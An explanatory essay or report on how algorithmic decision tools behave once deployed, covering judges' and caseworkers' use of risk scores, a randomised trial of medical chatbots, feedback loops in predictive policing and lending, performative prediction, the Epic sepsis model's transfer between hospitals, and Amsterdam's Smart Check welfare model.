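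Stevenson and Doleac suspect something similar in Virginia. The state's tool for sex offenders authorised longer sentences for people with high scores, but not shorter sentences for people with low scores. After its introduction, sentences for sex offenders fell on average. One possible explanation is that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they already favoured.

Virginia had a different aim for nonviolent offenders. It wanted to divert those at low risk from jail and prison. The scores influenced judges. Defendants who only just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they were often lenient with young defendants who had high scores.

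Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so a tool that predicts well will usually rate young people as risky. Judges have long regarded youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. According to the simulations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to older defendants if judges had always followed the tool, but the actual increase was 4 points.

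Partly as a result, the state achieved little of what it wanted. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. Strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. People who think sentencing should mainly prevent crime will see the judges' departures as errors, while those who think it should reflect blame will see many of them as correct. A metric based on new arrests cannot resolve that disagreement.

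### Counting the same facts twice

Court records rarely show how a person combines a score with the rest of the file. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied this experimentally. They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 defendants released before trial. The tool was well calibrated and about as accurate as those used in American courts. They then asked 554 people, recruited online, to estimate the chance that each of 25 defendants would miss court or be arrested again. A randomly chosen group also saw the tool's prediction, and everyone earned more for accurate answers.

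People did better when they saw the tool's predictions, but still worse than the tool alone. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the tool, 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the tool alone.

The participants also used the predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. When the tool's prediction was higher than people's unaided estimate, they moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% of the way for white defendants. They went above the tool's prediction 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants.

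Green and Chen found no significant association between a defendant's race and how far people departed from the tool's score once they accounted for other facts. People raised their estimates for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included those facts, so the participants were counting them twice. A judge who reads a criminal record alongside a score based on that record could easily do the same.

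The effect is smaller than the percentages suggest. On average, a higher prediction from the tool raised people's estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, and the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. The experiment is better evidence that a calibrated tool can lead to uneven judgements than of how uneven judgements are in court.

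Risk scores may also make officials care more about reducing risk and less about other goals, a possibility Green and Chen (2020) raise in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. A NeurIPS talk on their experiments in pretrial release and lending, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more risk-averse. If judges react the same way, even a perfectly accurate score could upset the balance courts are supposed to strike between safety and liberty.

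### How child welfare workers narrowed a gap

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on county records. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care if it did.

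Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The county has never automated the decision in this way. They first reported a racial gap of 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points for the workers using it. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reported these rates of investigation:

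| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers kept the gap about the same as before they had the tool. The result depends partly on the cut-off of 15, which produces one of the larger gaps for the tool alone. But the tool's gap was wider than the workers' at every cut-off the researchers tried. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since a group of children in greater danger might need more investigations.

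Thirteen workers and supervisors told the researchers how they used the scores. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families, and too little to the allegation itself. In one case, a family with a long history of using public services got a score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating. In another, the tool gave a low-risk rating to a report that a mother had withheld her daughter's prescribed medicine, but the caseworker wanted to investigate.

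These accounts are plausible, but the original figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the gap narrowed mainly because workers so often disagreed with the tool about children in both groups, as in the earlier example of even-handed overrides. Workers investigated about 69% of the Black children and 65% of the white children whom the tool rated high-risk, and about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children with lower scores. They were slightly more likely to investigate Black children in each category, which may be partly because Black children in the high-risk category more often had the very highest scores. Some of the disagreement was only apparent, because a technical fault showed workers wrong scores for some reports until December 2017, whereas the researchers used the corrected ones.

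In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the same fault to study how the county's workers responded to erroneous scores. They found no racial difference in willingness to follow the recommendation that would have added to existing injustice. Cheng and colleagues read the study as evidence that these workers can reliably correct for the tool's limitations.

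Nobody has shown that the workers' decisions were more accurate overall. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, and in the second, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues therefore withdrew any conclusion about which is better.

Scores sometimes reduce bias in the people who use them. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. It proposes that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

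### Medical advice from chatbots

A model's test results can also mislead when members of the public use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

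| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right response about as often as the people with a chatbot, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in two places. First, people often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below the models' results on their own. Second, many users left that condition out of their final answer even when it had come up. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than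 chance at picking the correct ones.

Standard tests did not predict how well people did with the models. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to people's results. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model, the simulated patients did better than the participants had.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. A newer chatbot might ask about missing symptoms more reliably, so these percentages are a poor guide to what people would achieve today. But better exam results alone would not show that people do better with newer chatbots. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks still skip the stage at which a patient's worries become a clear description of a case. Doctors do much of their work at this stage. In a classic study of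 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper also cites 2026 tests in which public chatbots still gave problematic or unsafe answers to patients' questions.

### When a human decision is a safeguard

Companies and agencies often defend a model by saying that a human makes the final decision. For example, according to Albright, the manufacturer of the health care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need called its recommendation "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients. Kentucky's judges also had many other facts to consider, but the recommendation they received still changed their decisions.

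A person can act as a safeguard only if they notice when the model is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. People may miss a system's error, or follow its advice without considering evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a human's. Either tendency can make the final decision worse.

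Green and Chen's participants were poor at telling when to trust the tool. Their ratings of its accuracy and fairness had no significant relationship to how accurate and fair it had been on the cases they saw. The more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. Expertise may not solve this, as Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone.

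Allegheny's workers had several advantages over these people. They knew the details of the allegation, which the tool did not use, and had learned some of the tool's weaknesses. A caseworker and a supervisor reviewed each report, often consulting colleagues. They could also disagree with the tool, and supervisors overrode 21% of the cases that it marked for mandatory investigation. A Kentucky judge, by contrast, had a few minutes on the phone, without the defendant present. These differences probably matter, but no experiment has varied them one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

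Discretion is easiest to defend when the decision-maker knows something relevant that the model does not, or pursues a legitimate aim that the model leaves out, as Virginia's judges did with young defendants. It is harder to defend when the decision-maker gives extra weight to facts already in the score. An agency can't use the model's error rates to distinguish these cases. For each decision, it needs a record of the score, the outcome chosen, the reason for any override and the group of the person being scored. Allegheny County gave outside researchers much of this data, but Cheng and colleagues note that agencies are often reluctant to disclose how they make decisions.

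## How decisions change later data and the people scored

The most immediate effect of a new tool is on how a judge responds to a score. Over months or years, the tool may also change what an institution records, how its staff work and how the people scored fare. Overlooking such changes is the ripple effect trap, one of the traps listed by Selbst and colleagues. One of their examples concerns two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already in a power struggle, and they began fighting over who could manage the scanners and interpret the results.

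Disputes like that are hard to foresee, but two other indirect effects are regular enough for researchers to model mathematically. A system's decisions can determine which outcomes enter the records it later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. They can also change the people it scores, for instance by leaving a borrower with a debt they can't repay.

### The Oakland simulation

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. But officers are more likely to record crime in places they already patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated the consequences for drug crime in Oakland, California.

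They first estimated drug use without police data, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of past crimes to predict the next day's crime in each square of a grid, and flags the squares with the highest predictions. If police had followed it throughout 2011, they would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

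This first result involves no feedback. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime in the flagged squares and putting the extra crimes into the records used for later forecasts. The algorithm assigned an increasingly high probability to most crime being in the squares it had already flagged.

The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows that a loop can arise but not how strong it would be in practice. The Markup (2021), an American newsroom, points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that few independent reviews exist because vendors have not released their raw data. Another objection is that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

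### How a small difference can absorb all the patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day has two steps:

1. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
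2. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

Let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of balls, and λ<sub>A</sub> the chance that a visit to A turns up a crime. The chance that A gains a ball on a given day is then:

*n*<sub>A</sub>/(*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>) × λ<sub>A</sub>

The fraction causes the trouble, because it makes a district's new records depend on its old ones as well as on its crime.

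Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. On the first day the officer draws black, goes to B and finds a crime, so B's chance of a patrol rises from 50% to 67%. The officer goes to B again on the second day and finds nothing, then finds another crime there on the third, which raises B's chance to 75%. The two districts may have the same crime rate, but A now has only a 25% chance of each patrol, so officers have few opportunities to find crime there and correct the record.

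If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the rates differ at all, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10% and 11%, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Leaving luck aside, a force that starts with ten records per district and never discards any would log about 30,000 crimes before B got even two-thirds of the patrols. The loop runs much faster if the police forget old records. Suppose they make 1,000 patrols a month and divide them according to the previous month's records alone:

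| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8 | 101 |

Crime rates stay at 10% in A and 11% in B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 524 to B every month, but the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% each month. Real systems fall between these extremes. Ensign and colleagues trained PredPol on the previous 180 days of data in their simulation.

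They also propose a correction in which the officer, after finding a crime, draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. In practice, this means ignoring a discovered crime with a probability equal to the district's share of patrols. Suppose B gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. Officers find 90 crimes in B and 10 in A. The police keep a tenth of B's records and nine-tenths of A's, which leaves nine for each district, matching their equal crime rates.

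A department could filter its data this way without access to the software's workings. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the two Oakland districts with the most records. In their urn model, it lowered one district's eventual share of patrols from 100% to about 57%, the level its estimated drug use would justify.

### Reported crime and the evidence from cities

The urn model assumes that the records contain only crimes found by officers on patrol. Residents also report crimes, including in districts with no officers. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives district B about 54% of patrols in the long run. Its crime would justify 52%, so the error is small compared with the runaway result, in which one district gets 100%. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offences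 that police find by looking for them.

Predictions based on victims' reports can be skewed if residents of some districts report crime less often than others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used such reports. The models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the actual level of crime. Correcting the data for differences in police patrols would not fix this error.

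There is little field evidence. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, human analysts chose 20 hotspots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. Racial patterns in arrests did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the algorithm, which is when a feedback loop would matter.

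Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing with Baltimore's crime records. Feedback loops developed under both PredPol and hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where recorded crime is densest. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. They warn that PredPol might do worse over a longer period because its bias grew faster. But in most settings, the gap in police presence grew fastest under a version of hot spots policing that used only the past month's records, as one would expect if relying only on recent records speeds up the loop.

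In some settings, the Baltimore loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland. An assessor therefore can't assume that a loop found in one city will harm the same group in another, and Semsar and colleagues recommend simulating each city separately.

### Loans that lower credit scores

In the urn model, patrols change what the police know about a district but not the district itself. A loan, by contrast, changes the borrower's finances. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* whether fairness rules for lending still help a disadvantaged group after accounting for this effect.

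In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and a borrower who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the average change from a loan is:

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

The average change in a borrower's score is zero when ρ, the probability of repayment, is two-thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15, even though most such borrowers repay.

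Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans, and call the result an *outcome curve*. The following table gives one for an invented group of 100 people. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay:

| Share of group approved | Repayment chance of the latest 20 borrowers | Their average change in score | Change in the whole group's average |
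|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 40% | −60.0 | −3.0 |
| 100% | 40% | −60.0 | −15.0 |

The curve rises while each new borrower has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls. It crosses zero when the bank approves 75% of the group.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it makes money only on loans to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Left alone, it would lend to the first 20 people and raise the group's average by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues assume banks are generally more cautious than borrowers need them to be. Under that assumption, lending for profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may exclude people a loan would help.

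Suppose a rule requires the bank to approve the same share of this group as of a richer one. If that share is 40%, the group's average score rises more than it would without the rule. At 60% it still rises, but less than it would without the rule. At 80% it falls, so the rule harms the people it is meant to protect. This is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less by making some bad loans than by turning away good customers in the larger group.

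The same thing happened when Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank's loss from a default was four times its profit from a repayment, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. When the loss was ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that equal rates did not lower the average. A different rule, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, did not lower it in either case. But that rule isn't always better, because in some populations it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

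The repayment rates in this exercise come from data, but the researchers chose the 75 and 150 points. If a default lowered a score by 300 points, a loan would raise scores on average only when the chance of repayment was above 80%, and harm would begin sooner. The model also covers a single round of lending and assumes that a rejection leaves the applicant's score unchanged. If the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, fairness rules help in a wider range of cases.

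### When fairer lending benefits the lender

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) get a more hopeful result from a similar model, in which a lender can gain later by lending now to applicants slightly below its break-even point. A loan right at that point costs the lender nothing on average, and a borrower who repays comes back as a safer customer.

In one model, a fairness rule never lowers any group's approval rate, and a lender counts only the profits and losses on loans it makes. If repayment improves a borrower's later chances of repaying, giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake even for the lender, because some fairer policy would reduce its losses, the burden of rejection on the worst-off group, or both, without increasing either. If the rule can also reduce approvals for the better-off group, this result holds only if the lender's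 gain on one group outweighs its loss on the other.

This is compatible with the harm Liu and colleagues found. In the example above, the bank lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, but loans help borrowers with a chance as low as 67%. Some extra lending in that gap can help both sides, while lending well below 67% causes the harm.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn lenders who judge a model by its accuracy that accuracy can improve because borrowers are worse off. A borrower who defaults and drops to a very low score becomes easier to classify.

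*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Cohen and colleagues in which lending policy also changes loan demand and the mix of applicants, and fairness constraints again have unintended long-run effects. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers changing credit scores when a lender sees repayment only from people it approved, a recording problem like the one in policing. In its simulation, a lender using a new training method achieved the same fairness as one that could see every outcome.

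None of this shows how often fairness rules harm real borrowers. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains why such evidence is missing. Credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed approval rule, and a live experiment would require rules that researchers expect to hurt a protected group. Such an experiment would be hard to defend ethically and would conflict with fair-lending regulations.

### Performative prediction

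*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers a general theory of such effects. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at its normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate through higher interest. The bank predicts 10% and sees 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. After another retraining it sees 18.75%, and with further rounds the default rate approaches 20%. At 20% the prediction is correct, so retraining no longer changes it.

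Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the population that results from using it, and ℓ for its error on a case *Z*. A model θ* is stable if:

θ* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>Z ~ D(θ*)</sub> [ℓ(*Z*; θ)]

In words, no other model has a lower average error on the population that θ* itself produces.

A stable model can still do harm. The bank's forecast is now accurate, but twice as many borrowers default as before. In the urn example, every patrol can end up going to district B. All newly discovered crimes then come from B, as the model predicts. Both systems would pass an accuracy test on fresh data.

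Retraining reliably leads to a stable model only if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the population. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues that breaks the second condition, an event happens only if the model puts its chance below one half, so retraining flips between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Their theory also assumes that the same model would produce the same population whenever someone used it, although later researchers have studied effects that vary over time.

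Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, examine what an organisation can learn from people who have already reacted to its predictions. In the worst case, its existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. They prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, so a system with large effects may be especially hard to evaluate from its own data.

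### What an assessor can measure before use

Some warning signs are visible before anyone uses the system. For a policing tool, an assessor can check what share of the records covers incidents that officers discovered themselves and how quickly old records drop out. For a lending tool, the assessor can estimate the chance of repayment just above the proposed cut-off and compare it with the level below which loans start to hurt borrowers. That comparison requires an estimate of how a default affects borrowers, which a lender may be able to get from past customers' records.

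Simulation can then show which assumptions matter most. *FairSense* (2025) does this for several systems, including a policing model that sends extra officers to the 50 locations with the highest predicted crime. If a harmful feedback loop appears under every plausible set of assumptions, the agency has a good reason to change the design. If it appears only when officers find far more crime in flagged areas, the agency knows to monitor how much crime they find there.

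Some effects of an AI system appear only once it is in use, which is one reason to monitor it after launch. Patrols may deter crime, which could weaken the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime. Rejected loan applicants may turn to worse lenders. Selbst and colleagues add that judges may treat risk scores differently once they see them often.

Some of these effects may never appear in the system's own records. A bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a police force doesn't count crimes that nobody saw or reported. An agency can look for an outside source, as Lum and Isaac did with the health survey, or make a small random share of decisions without the model. Random approval may be acceptable for small loans, but Valdrighi and colleagues note the ethical problem with deciding bail by a coin flip. The agency has to plan for either method before launch,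 because it usually can't recover the missing outcomes later.

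## Moving a model to a new setting and testing it there

Many agencies lack the data or staff to train a model, so they buy one from a vendor or adopt a public one. Its test results usually come from tests on other people in another place, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. An agency that relies on those results risks the portability trap, the mistake of reusing a tool where the assumptions behind it may not hold.

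### What changes with the place

Selbst and colleagues trace the trap to programmers' training, which teaches them to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages this habit because it treats predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or a new employee will do badly as the same task of sorting cases into two classes. But methods for making such predictions fair rely on assumptions about the setting. Some assume that the records are close to the facts that matter, and others that the groups are broadly alike. Either assumption may hold in one county's courts but not in another's. A designer can avoid this problem by building in one court's rules and habits, but the tool will then fit only that court.

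Moving a model to a new hospital can change its inputs, since a hospital that is slow to run blood tests gives it less data. It can change what the label means, because hospitals bill for the same illness in different ways. It can also change how much harm a mistake does. A false alarm wastes a few minutes on a well-staffed ward, but on a short-staffed one it may take the only free nurse away from someone who is ill.

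Statisticians can correct for some of this. Suppose a tool catches 70% of the people who have an outcome and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. Where half of all people have the outcome, the tool correctly flags 350 of every 1,000 people and wrongly flags 100, so 78% of its flags are right. Where only a tenth have it, the tool correctly flags 70 and wrongly flags 180, so 28% are right. Statisticians who know the new base rate can raise the cut-off or recalculate the probabilities. If the new population is older, for example, they can retrain the model with more weight on the older people in the original data.

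Computer scientists call such methods domain adaptation. The methods describe a setting by a joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*), which is how often inputs *X* and labels *Y* occur together, and correct for shifts in it. Selbst and colleagues accept that this makes a model somewhat portable, but think the distribution captures too little of what differs between places. P(*X*, *Y*) can be identical in two counties even if one responds to a high score with a reminder and the other with jail.

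### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise the condition as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

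Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only about 12% of the alerts were right. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

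The two AUC figures differ partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. One of them, Karandeep Singh, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Because the definitions differed, we can't use the comparison to measure how much accuracy the model lost by moving to Michigan. The comparison does show that a hospital could not rely on Epic's figure to judge how much the model would help its doctors.

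Timing makes an even larger difference. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun ordering tests or treatment. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected an infection. Early scores also use less data, which may explain part of the drop.

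Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It beat the first version at every site, but the sites differed considerably:

| | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
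|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Epic's model did best where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worst at the two specialist centres, whose patients were more complex. An earlier study of the first version across nine hospitals found a similar pattern, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. False alarms remain a burden, because staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case due within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using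 the first version.

### Ways to test in place

The cheapest test is *local validation*, in which an institution runs the model on its own past records and compares the scores with the recorded outcomes. It needs an analyst, access to the records and a sensible label. It can show whether the model ranks people well, where to set the cut-off and whether error rates differ between groups, but not how staff will use the scores.

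In *silent running*, the model scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores. This exposes problems that may not show up in stored records, such as a test result that reaches the system hours after the model needed it. Silent running delays the model's use and often adds work, since someone may have to investigate flagged cases just to learn whether the flags were right. It is also much easier before staff come to rely on a tool. In the four-site sepsis study, the hospitals ran the old model silently once the new one was raising alerts, but they could not run both silently at the same time because doctors depended on them.

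A *limited pilot* uses the scores in real decisions, for a short time or in one office. An agency can see only at this stage whether staff trust the tool too much, ignore it or run out of time to follow up on its scores. But a pilot exposes real people to the tool's mistakes and may be too small to reveal differences between groups. The agency also has nothing to compare the results with unless some cases still go through the old process.

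A *randomised rollout* deals with that last problem by choosing at random which offices or people get the tool first. Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret. For example, pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced risk scores in 2017, but Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that such successes are difficult to separate from wider reforms of prosecution. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In another trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it, which no test of the tool's accuracy would have predicted.

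Randomised trials require many people and take a long time. Researchers need about 1,250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 70% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. They need more if they randomise whole schools, because students in the same school tend to resemble each other.

*Monitoring after launch* gives weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but it is the only one of these tests that can continue for as long as people use the system, which matters for slow effects such as feedback loops. However, the tool changes the outcomes used to judge it. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. Alerts could also have made the model in the sepsis study look more accurate by prompting orders for antibiotics and cultures, which the researchers used to help identify cases. Wong and colleagues found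 no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version's launch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

Outsiders rarely get to do such monitoring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which independently audited a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions, notes that there are few evaluations of public systems in use.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through several of these stages with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The city gave them the model and its documentation but could not legally share applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters therefore sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

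A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review account carried by the Pulitzer Center. In 2019 the city began designing a system called Smart Check to take over the first reading. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

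The designers took unusual care. They used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city's public entry for the project in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists data protection and human rights impact assessments, and staff training against over-reliance on the model. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the application.

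The training data were a weakness from the start. They came from past investigations, 3,400 of them according to the Pulitzer Center article. More than half of the cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Those last details come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which also gives several fairness measures for the first model:

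| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly. But the model's flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often than its flags on others.

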